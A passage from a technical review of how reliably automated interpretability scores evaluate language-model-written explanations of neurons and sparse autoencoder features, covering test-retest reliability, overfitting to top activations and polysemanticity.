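| Corpus: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw: five random selections of texts from the Pile | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
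| Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase: the original explanation and three rewordings | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores barely change when an explanation is reworded without changing its meaning. Gemini Flash both wrote and graded the rewordings, which could have inflated the agreement, but the ICCs on Pythia were still 0.80 and 0.87 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewordings instead.

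All four scores repeat poorly when the texts change. Scores from other tests involving language models can be more repeatable. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), for example, reports ICCs between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs on a coding benchmark.

The lists of top features were just as unstable. On Pythia, the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw and the top ten in another shared about 0.3 features on average, slightly fewer than two random lists would. A researcher who picked the ten best-explained features for closer study would therefore pick almost entirely different ones after another draw. Lists from two paraphrases of the same explanations shared about seven of the ten features.

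The researchers also compared these effects with the effect of SAE design. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 59 percent of the variance to the draw of texts and less than 7 percent to design in the main text, but 50 and 2 percent in the appendix table. In both cases, the draw of texts matters far more. The percentages for the five sources in that table add up to about 100, so they seem to be shares of the variance from those sources alone, excluding the differences between features that the scores are meant to detect.

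The percentages also exaggerate how much corpus matters when someone compares the average scores of two SAEs. For detection on Pythia, the table gives corpus 60 percent and SAE design 1 percent, yet the average score differs only a little more between corpora (0.655 to 0.688) than between designs (0.657 to 0.678). The corpus figure must therefore include changes in individual features' scores that largely cancel out in the average. The design figure can't include such changes, because different SAEs have different features, with no one-to-one match between them. The percentages are still good evidence that scores for individual features are unstable.

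### What changes from one draw to the next

According to the appendix, each draw takes ten texts at random from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly. The explainer writes a new explanation from them, and the grader gives it a new score. A low ICC across draws could therefore come from differences in the explanations, in the texts used for scoring, or in both.

The researchers attribute the variation in scores to the texts used for scoring, and the results for one Pythia feature support this. In three of the five draws, the feature received exactly the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores in those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while the detection score was 0.65 each time.

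The other experiments also suggest that simulation scores depend most on which texts the explainer describes. On Pythia, the ICC for simulation is 0.86 when only the wording changes and 0.57 when a different explainer describes the same texts. It falls to about zero only when the texts change. Explanations from different draws of texts resembled each other more than explanations from different explainers did, but their simulation scores agreed much less. Researchers therefore can't tell whether scores are stable just by checking whether the explanations stay similar.

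Another problem appears in the average scores for each draw, which the researchers publish but describe as mostly stable.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

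Each of these averages covers over 150 features, so errors that were independent from feature to feature would have nearly canceled out. Instead, the averages for simulation range from −0.13 to 0.52, and the two models' averages rise and fall together almost perfectly. The models have different features, so the features can't be the cause. Something about the procedure moved all the scores at once. One guess is that the software used the same random seed for every feature. A given draw would then have always picked texts at the same ranks and listed them in the same order, and the grader's answers may have depended partly on that order.

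The researchers used the simple ICC for draws, which a shared shift distorts. Their published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the consistency ICC, which ignores the shift. For simulation, this estimate is about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The shift therefore explains why the published figures are negative, but reliability is very poor even when the shift is ignored.

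The result also may not fully apply to simulation as OpenAI designed it. The paper describes a prediction for every token, but the prompt in its appendix calls for one number per text. A correlation based on so few numbers is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.33 for ten texts and 0.23 for 20 if the true correlation is near zero. Within each draw on Pythia, the scores had standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.35, so chance alone could have produced most of the differences between features. Token-by-token simulation might be more reliable, which researchers could test by repeating the experiment with the original prompt.

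### How many draws would be enough

Averaging several draws makes a score more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If one test has reliability $\rho$, the average of $n$ such tests has reliability

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.178 across draws. Reaching 0.75 takes

$$n = \frac{0.75 \times (1 - 0.178)}{0.178 \times (1 - 0.75)} \approx 13.9$$

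or 14 draws, each with a new explanation and new scores. The confidence interval around the ICC allows anything from about 10 to 21. On Apertus, where the ICC is 0.071, the answer is about 40.

Each of these detection scores used only ten activating texts and ten inactive ones, whereas Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts in total. If all the error came from the choice of scoring texts, using 200 would raise the reliability to about 0.68 without any new explanations. More texts would help less if part of the error came from the explanations. An experiment could separate these two sources of error by scoring one explanation on several sets of texts, then scoring several explanations on one set.

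Low reliability also hides agreement between different scores. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, give the standard formula for this effect, which psychologists call attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{ICC_x \times ICC_y}$$

Suppose that the true scores for fuzzing and detection correlate at 0.8. With the Pythia ICCs across draws, 0.349 and 0.178, researchers would observe

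$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.349 \times 0.178} \approx 0.20$$

Fuzzing and detection largely agree, but someone who saw a correlation of 0.2 might conclude that they measure different things. The formula assumes that the two scores' errors are unrelated. If both scores come from the same draw of texts, an unlucky draw could lower them together and make the observed correlation too high instead. In either case, a correlation between two explanation scores is hard to interpret without their reliabilities. Li and colleagues (2024) dropped a score based on a language model from their comparison because its reliability was too low.

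The same formula limits how well a score can predict any outcome. Even if the true detection scores completely determined an outcome, scores from a single draw with an ICC of 0.178 would correlate with it at only 0.42.

### When a low ICC does less harm

A score can change with the corpus and still be correct. For one Apertus feature, the explainer's output described titles and headings when it was given texts from the Pile, passive constructions when given Wikipedia, and assembly language when given GitHub code. The simulation score was 0.81 on C4 and 0.48 on code. If the feature responds to different things in prose and in code, each score may be right for its own corpus, and averaging them would hide the difference.

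van der Ben and colleagues accept that point, but they note that the scores disagree even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. That is a fair reply, though their design can't show how much of the disagreement is due to the corpus. They scored each feature once per corpus, and another draw from the Pile alone is enough to scramble the simulation scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks graded by language models, warns that an experiment with a single run can't measure its own noise, and uses three runs for that reason. Several draws from each corpus would solve the problem here.

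A low ICC can also mean that the units hardly differ. A bathroom scale accurate to within a kilogram can't rank people whose weights are all within half a kilogram of each other, even if it is working properly. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, ask why robust laboratory tasks often don't produce reliable differences between people. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people find it harder to name blue ink when the word is "red" than when it is "blue". This effect is easy to demonstrate even in a small group, but when researchers measure it twice in the same people, the two results often correlate poorly.

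Detection showed a similar pattern. With ten texts of each kind and yes-or-no answers, the score can only move in steps of 0.05. The published standard deviations and ICC imply a typical error of about 0.05 on Pythia, which is the effect of one changed answer. Detection was therefore fairly precise, but the true scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so there was almost no difference between features for it to detect. The same test would have a higher ICC if the features included some very clear ones and some hopeless ones.

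Fuzzing has a related problem, because its averages are between 0.51 and 0.58 in every condition, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. The researchers conclude from its low ICC across paraphrases that fuzzing responds more to an explanation's wording than to its meaning. To establish this, they would also need to show that grading the same wording twice gives consistent results.

Simulation has no such excuse. Even after removing the shared shift, its typical error on Pythia is about 0.25.

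A third reply is that researchers who compare two SAEs need only the averages. Errors that are independent from feature to feature largely cancel in an average, and Karvelis and Diaconescu confirm that random error doesn't bias the raw difference between two groups. But random error does shrink the standardized difference (the difference divided by the standard deviation) by a factor of $\sqrt{ICC}$. With detection's ICC of 0.178, a true standardized difference of 0.5 would look like 0.21. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 700 features in total, compared with about 125 if the scores were perfectly reliable. An SAE has thousands of features, so researchers can test that many.

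The reply therefore works for detection, whose averages on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws. It doesn't work for simulation, whose averages moved by up to 0.65 between draws, because adding features can't remove an error that all of them share. The largest difference between SAE designs on Pythia was 0.15. Two designs scored in the same study, on the same draws, might still be comparable if the shift affects them equally, but scores from separate papers are not comparable. *Ask Which, Not How Good* similarly argues that running more test items, the standard response to noise in benchmarks, doesn't help with some kinds of noise.

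### The stability check

van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers run a stability check before they interpret a difference in scores. The researchers choose one part of the procedure, repeat the whole evaluation several times while changing only that part, and calculate two numbers. The default is to change the random draw, because it is the cheapest thing to repeat and often the least stable.

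The ICC should be at least 0.5. The other number, the Jaccard lift, should be at least 2. To calculate it, researchers take the $m$ highest-scoring units from each of two runs and divide the number of units on both lists by the number on at least one list. They then divide the result by $m/(2N-m)$, roughly what random lists from $N$ units would give. A lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random lists would. If either number is too low, the researchers advise against using the score to compare results across papers, or at least urge caution.

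On Pythia, detection fails the first part of the check, with an ICC of 0.178 across draws, but narrowly passes the second, with a lift of 2.09 for the top ten. Simulation fails both parts.

The lift threshold is too lenient for anyone who wants to study particular units. With 239 features, two top-ten lists that share a single feature have a lift of about 2.5 and would pass. With 10,000, one shared feature would give a lift of over 100. Reporting how many of the ten units recur would be more informative. An ICC of 0.5 is also a low standard, since it means that half of the variance is error. A shared shift in scores lowers the simple ICC just as disagreement about individual units does, so researchers should report the average score for each run and the consistency ICC beside it.

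The same paper recommends that every study state its corpus, how it selected the activating texts and how many it used, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. The grader belongs on that list too. The experiments kept it fixed, so they don't show how much the scores depend on it. On an evaluation similar to detection, *C$^{2}$R* (2026) reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between the scores from two models, but both models are from OpenAI.

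Anyone relying on a label also needs to know whether repeating the process would produce the same explanation. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a method for testing this in vision models. They repeatedly resample the images used to identify a neuron's concept, record which concepts result, and report a set of candidates with a statistical guarantee on how often such a set will contain the right one. A large set means that the data don't clearly support a single label. The method chooses from a fixed list of concepts, so using it for free-text explanations would require a way to decide when two explanations mean the same thing.

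## Explanations that fit only the examples they were chosen on

A score can be consistent across repeated measurements and still overstate how good an explanation is. In statistics, a model overfits when it fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data. Similarly, an explanation overfits when it describes the unit's behavior better on the texts used to write or choose it than on text in general.

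An explanation can fit only the examples it was chosen on for two reasons. First, an explainer given only a unit's strongest activations may describe those correctly and miss the rest of what the unit does. If the scoring texts come from the same narrow range, the explanation will score high every time, and adding more texts of the same kind won't help. Second, if someone generates many explanations of one unit, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score is probably high partly by luck. In this case more scoring texts do help, because they reduce the effect of luck.

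### How accurate the best-scoring explanations were

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's explanations of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with the most successful explanations (those scoring at least 0.8). They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

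The researchers tested the "everything" part by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence. The explanation's precision is the share of these on which the neuron is active. They tested the "nothing else" part by searching a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the explanation. The recall is the share that fit.

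Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, averaged 0.56. On average, about a third of the strings an explanation covered did not activate its neuron, and the explanation missed half of the strings that did. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the correctly paired explanations did contain information about their neurons.

Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All 300 simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation shrinks when one of the quantities hardly varies. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero as active, while a simulation score depends mostly on strong activations. These facts make the result less damning, but OpenAI's method was supposed to explain these neurons well.

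Some of the faulty explanations were nearly right. One neuron had the explanation "days of the week", but it was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed only days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "a negligible impact" and "a drastic impact", and found that the neuron's activations were distributed in much the same way for big changes as for small ones. At least 6 of the 100 faulty explanations they inspected had a problem with opposites. Most of the errors, though, involved inputs with no connection to the explanation, which suggests that the neurons respond to several unrelated things.

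Explanations of SAE features have a similar problem. Paulo and colleagues scored explanations of more than 500 features on texts from every tenth of the activation range. Explanations written from the top examples were the best at rejecting inactive texts, but their accuracy fell faster than other explanations' did as activations got weaker. Scoring only on the top examples would have hidden this. Weaker activations can matter in practice. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labeled neurons from their top examples and sometimes found that a behavior they wanted to understand depended on activations below that range.

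### Why ten texts rarely expose a mistake

Huang and colleagues use an example to show how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common, the explanation's precision is 0.5.

With the usual five top texts and five random ones, the top five all contain "2000", which the explanation gets right. The mistake will normally show only if a random text contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all texts do, the chance of drawing at least one is

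$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one text in every thousand contains "2001", the random sample has a 0.5 percent chance of including one. The other 99.5 percent of the time, a simulator that follows the explanation exactly will get a perfect score. Researchers would need about 3,000 random texts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one "2001".

The calculation is a little too pessimistic, because a text that mentions 2000 may well mention 2001 too, so the top five texts could also expose the mistake. But this would lower the score only slightly. Suppose the ten texts have 640 tokens in total, five of which are "2000" and one of which is "2001". The simulated activations are then right on 639 tokens, and their correlation with the real activations is 0.91. Over the whole corpus, the correlation for a rare concept that is either present or absent is close to the square root of precision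 times recall, which here is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 1}$, or 0.71.

### Different meanings in different corpora

Even a large random sample represents only the corpus it came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the inputs that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron could seem to encode one simple concept in one corpus and a completely different one in another, although it actually encoded something far more complex.

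The same thing happened with weighted sums of activations, so the illusion isn't limited to single neurons. Someone who used only one corpus could find a clear meaning and have no reason to doubt it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its internal representation and partly to the corpora, each of which covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The sentences in one corpus that activate a neuron most strongly may share a topic that has little to do with the neuron's behavior on other text.

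Using a more varied corpus should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes its examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples includes text from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. The problem also persists in newer models and SAEs, as in the 2026 case of the Apertus feature whose explanation changed from corpus to corpus.

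### Which scores penalize a description that is too broad

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores used to evaluate explanations. They showed that nearly every published score compares two lists with one entry per input. One list contains the unit's activations, and the other records whether the explained concept is present, according to people, a labeled dataset or a model. A simulation score is the correlation between the lists. In a common test for image models, people say whether a unit's top images match its description. This test measures only recall, because nobody looks at the images on which the unit is inactive.

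In their example, a unit is active only on pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column of the table shows intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of images that both activate the unit and show the concept, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
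| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet". Only IoU scores "pet", the correct explanation, above the other three.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. Both start with the best available concept for a unit. The missing-labels test deletes about half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the number of labels doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad. Either change should lower the score. A score passes if it falls noticeably in more than 90 percent of cases, both for real units in image and language models and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table shows the results for 18 scores.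 An "inverse" score swaps the roles of the two lists.

| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Failed extra labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation with top-and-random sampling |
| Failed missing labels | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, difference in mean activation |
| Failed both | Accuracy, rank correlation, rank correlation with top-and-random sampling |
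| Borderline | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse area under the precision-recall curve |

Passing both tests doesn't prove that a score is good. Cosine similarity passed them, but it stops working if someone adds 1 to all of a unit's activations, a change that the next layer could cancel out.

Balanced accuracy and AUC, the usual summaries of detection performance, both fail the extra-labels test because most units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on one text in a thousand and its description covers twice as many texts as it should. The extra texts are about a thousandth of the inactive ones, so balanced accuracy falls by only about 0.0005.

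Correlation passes when it is computed on a full sample but fails with top-and-random sampling, for the same reason as in the "2001" example. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, and almost all of the wrong labels are on inputs that only the random half could include. If a unit is active on a share $\gamma$ of inputs, the chance that the random half has at least one wrong label is about $1-(1-\gamma)^{25}$. This formula comes close to their simulation results.

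| Share of inputs on which the unit is active | Chance of at least one wrong label, by the formula | How often the top-and-random correlation fell | How often the full-sample correlation fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 92.8% | 100% |
| 1% | 22% | 22.6% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.1% | 100% |

SAE features belong near the bottom of this table. Paulo and colleagues report that they activate on under 0.01 percent of the relevant texts. Their top-and-random simulation scores would barely change if a description were twice as broad as it should be.

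One objection is that real explanations aren't too broad at random. For example, someone might describe a dog unit as an animal unit. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on an image model with real broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They call the results essentially identical, and correlation and F1 still passed while the top-and-random version of correlation failed. But the numbers changed quite a bit. The top-and-random correlation fell in 70 percent of cases instead of 47, and balanced accuracy fell in 65 percent instead of none. This may be because the real categories were often more than twice as large as the original concept, which would make the mistake easier to catch.

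The researchers also used units whose correct explanations they already knew, such as the output units of an image classifier, and checked whether each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores close to 0, full-sample correlation averaged 0.88, the best result of any score, while correlation with top-and-random sampling averaged 0.66.

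### Oversampling with a correction

Researchers can use importance sampling to keep the efficiency of top-and-random sampling without its bias. Both methods pick informative inputs more often than uniform sampling would, but importance sampling then corrects for this, which top-and-random scoring does not. If an input was 100 times as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling, its contribution counts for a hundredth as much.

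*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to ratings of neurons in image models. Paying people to label every image for one neuron and one explanation would have cost about $600. Importance sampling required about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to estimate the full-sample correlation equally well.

Their method uses an image model that takes little compute to estimate where the concept is present, then favors images where that estimate and the neuron's activation suggest a large contribution to the correlation. The estimate helps catch explanations that are too broad. Sampling by activation alone would rarely select a text containing "2001", since the neuron is inactive there, though it still beat uniform sampling in their experiments. For language models, a small text model could probably supply the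 estimates, but the thirtyfold saving was measured on images and may not hold for text.

### Keeping the best of many explanations

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. For each neuron, the explainer wrote 25 descriptions from different sets of examples. A simulator scored each description on 25 texts that the explainer hadn't seen, 20 with top activations and 5 chosen at random, and the highest-scoring description went into the database.

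Keeping the highest-scoring of several candidate descriptions can produce much better explanations. For example, one neuron is active on word pieces such as the "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". Five of its candidate descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86, and only the highest-scoring one mentioned the word pieces. The average score of the best candidate kept rising as the number of candidates grew, regularly enough that results for up to 25 candidates predicted those for up to 50.

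A rising curve doesn't show that the explanations are improving, though, because luck alone would make it rise. Suppose 20 explanations are equally good and each score has normally distributed random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so luck would raise the highest score by about 0.19 on average.

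| Number of equally good explanations | Average gain from luck, with noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.25 |

When the explanations differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. The real fraction equals the reliability with which the scores distinguish the candidates. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 0.1, the reliability is 0.5 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.14. The winner of 20 then leads the average candidate by about 0.26. Half of this lead is real, so the winning explanation is about 0.13 better than average, and its score overstates its quality by the same amount.

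Only noise that affects the candidates differently matters for this calculation. If an unusual set of texts lowers all their scores equally, the same candidate still scores highest. The large errors van der Ben and colleagues found between draws of texts therefore can't go directly into the formula.

Choi and colleagues measured the inflation by rescoring the winning descriptions of 100 random neurons on a fresh set of texts. The new scores were often slightly lower, and they differed from the originals by 0.04 on average. The inflation was therefore at most about 0.04, much less than the 0.19 in the example, presumably because most of the differences between the candidates were real.

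Choosing the best explanation can still be unreliable when there are only a few texts. Chen compared 105 existing explanations of 49 features, about two per feature, on two test sets with ten texts per feature in each. The best explanation differed between two halves of the same set for 25 percent of the features in one set and 31 percent in the other. With two candidates, chance adds little to the winner's score but can easily determine which one wins.

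Selected explanations also become training data. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, used the trained version to label the whole model under study, and then trained a smaller explainer on a sample of those labels. Without this training, GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match what the trained version achieved with 50. Luck should largely average out over so many neurons, but a consistent weakness in the score would not.

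### Fresh texts and near misses

To keep luck from inflating the chosen explanation's score, researchers need three separate sets of texts: one for writing explanations, one for choosing among them, and one for scoring the chosen explanation. They can test a single explanation on texts the explainer never saw, but once they have used those texts to pick the best of 25 explanations, they need new texts to score it. The sets should also come from different documents, because two excerpts from one article share names and vocabulary.

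Choi and colleagues compared automated descriptions of 100 neurons with a human expert's. For each neuron, both sides chose their best description using one set of texts and reported its score on another. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. Because the scores came from fresh texts, lucky selection doesn't explain the difference, even though the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert about three. But the fresh set also consisted mostly of top activations, so a description that fits only those would score well on both sets. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't represent the neurons' full behavior.

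Finding descriptions that are too broad requires near misses, which are texts that fit or nearly fit the description but don't activate the unit. For "year 2000 and 2001", a near miss would be an inactive text containing "2001". If a careful grader scores that explanation by detection on 100 activating texts and 100 random inactive ones, the balanced accuracy will be about 1. If 50 of the inactive texts instead contain "2001", the grader will wrongly accept them, and the score will drop to 0.75.

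Researchers can find near misses in different ways. Huang and colleagues had a model write sentences from the explanation, and measured a precision of 0.64 for explanations that had scored at least 0.8. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes discrimination scoring, which uses texts that activate similar features. It first finds the features most often active on the same texts as the feature being tested. A grader then rates how well the explanation fits two texts, one that activates the tested feature and one that activates a similar feature instead. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates the tested feature gets the higher rating.

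*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes feature absorption in SAEs, in which a general feature, such as one for math, doesn't activate on a text about algebra because a more specific feature activates instead. The explanation "math" is then nearly right for the general feature, but the error shows up only when someone tests it on algebra.

A score based on near misses depends heavily on how many there are and how close they are. In the example, 100 near misses instead of 50 would have lowered the balanced accuracy to 0.5. Such scores are useful for comparing explanations on the same texts, but they don't estimate how often an explanation is wrong on ordinary text. Testing with sentences written from an explanation also can't show what the explanation leaves out. Huang and colleagues found a recall of 0.50 by searching natural text for everything that activated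 each neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of test in this way.

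## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Some units can't be explained both briefly and accurately, whichever texts are chosen, because they have no single pattern to describe. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to only one.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A model can represent a concept as a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If most concepts are absent from most texts, the model can use these extra directions with little interference between concepts. Each neuron then takes part in several patterns. Superposition may not be the only cause.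 *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* mentions earlier work in which polysemantic neurons arose by accident, from noise or from penalties used in training.

Psychologists face a similar problem with tests. If an exam is half arithmetic and half spelling, a pupil who gets 50 percent may be mediocre at both, or perfect at one and hopeless at the other. The total is easy to interpret only if the exam is unidimensional, meaning that a single attribute accounts for performance on all the questions. Anyone who treats the activation of a unit labeled "deception" as a measure of deception assumes that the unit is unidimensional. Grading one short text with one number relies on the same assumption.

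### What a score of 0.7 can mean

Suppose a unit is equally active in $k$ unrelated contexts, each covering a small share $q$ of all tokens, and the explanation names one of them. The simulator predicts that context perfectly and gives 0 everywhere else. The true activations have variance $kq(1-kq)$, the simulated ones have variance $q(1-q)$, and their covariance is $q(1-kq)$, so the correlation is

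$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-kq}{k(1-q)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Detection scores fall more slowly. The grader accepts one in $k$ of the activating texts and rejects nearly all the others.

| Unrelated contexts | Simulation score if the explanation names one | Balanced accuracy in detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

A monosemantic unit with a correct explanation can also score 0.71. Suppose the simulator marks exactly the right tokens but predicts the same level for all of them, while the true activations have strength 1 on four-fifths of those tokens and strength 6 on the rest. For a rare concept, the correlation is then close to the average strength on those tokens divided by the square root of the average squared strength, which is 2/√8, or 0.71. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by checking what share of the active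 tokens the simulator left at zero, which is half in the first case and none in the second.

A unit may also respond more strongly in one context than in another. If its activation is 10 in one context and 3 in another, equally common one, an explanation that covers only the stronger context scores √(100/109), or 0.96. If the weaker context is ten times as common as the stronger one, the explanation misses ten of every eleven activations but still scores 0.73. With top-and-random sampling, all the top texts come from the stronger context, so the score can be close to 1 if the few random texts contain neither context.

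Adding the missing meaning can lower the score. In the case with equally common contexts, suppose a better explanation includes both meanings but not which one activates the neuron more, so the simulator predicts the same level for each. The correlation is then 13 divided by √(109 × 2), or 0.88, compared with 0.96 for the incomplete explanation.

### The 2023 search for explainable directions

If concepts correspond to directions, neurons may be the wrong things to explain. A direction's activation is a weighted sum of the activations of a layer's neurons. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind Bills and colleagues' 2023 project, searched for directions that were easier to explain.

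According to Atkinson and Feucht, the search starts from a random direction. GPT-4 explains it and simulates its activations in the usual way. The program then holds the simulated activations fixed and adjusts the direction's weights to raise the correlation between the simulated and true activations. This works because the correlation changes smoothly with the weights. GPT-4 then explains the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeats.

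In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718. The neurons in that layer averaged 0.147, and about 98.5 percent of neurons scored below 0.718.

The same explainer and simulator were able to describe directions in the same layer, so they can't be the only reason that neurons scored badly. But the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so a high score is less impressive than for a unit found another way. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses these directions, or how much of the layer's activity they account for. Directions can mislead as neurons can, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the meanings of weighted sums also depended on the corpus.

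### How many things an SAE feature responds to

SAEs learn thousands of directions at once, without using explanations in training. If concepts are rare and seldom appear together, an SAE can reconstruct a layer's activity efficiently by giving each concept its own feature.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives a small example of how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can fail. A layer has two neurons and three concepts. The first neuron carries the strength of concept A, and the second carries the strength of B minus the strength of C. On an input where the strengths of A, B and C are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the neurons' activations are 0.5 and 0.2. The best SAE for this layer recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so B, the strongest concept, appears weaker than A, and C appears absent. If C had been absent, the SAE would have recovered A and B exactly. The paper proves that recovery is complete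 when concepts are so rare that two hardly ever occur together, but not in general.

Concepts that often occur together cause a different problem. In the toy model of *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), an SAE with a limited budget of active features reconstructs its input better if it combines such concepts into one polysemantic feature. The model makes strong simplifications, such as concept directions exactly at right angles, but researchers do find polysemantic features in practice. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports one that activates on both baked cookies and browser cookies, and another that activates on both sudden, brief events and Adobe Flash. A different training method produced separate features for the two kinds of cookie. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the texts that activate one polysemantic feature in an SAE with about 4,000 features activate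 several distinct features in an SAE with about 131,000, including one for the Transformers franchise.

A feature that responds to both meanings of "cookie" can be counted as responding to one thing, the word, or to two, its meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning ("bank" for money and for rivers) with pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. In all nine models they tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, neuron activity was more similar for the pairs that shared a word. In SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18 and 36 percent of the features active on ambiguous words hardly distinguished the words' senses. For GPT-2, an SAE with four times as many features did no better.

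A feature that responds to the word "bank" in all its senses has a good short explanation, and a simulator could score well with it. It is polysemantic only if features are supposed to track meanings. Shared words don't account for most polysemantic neurons, though. Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for shared words, which reclassified 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the flagged GPT-2 neurons. They consider this a conservative estimate. Their most striking SAE feature fails to distinguish the senses of 232 different words and is active on 47.5 percent of inputs, so it can't be a detector for any one word. Neuronpedia labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale".

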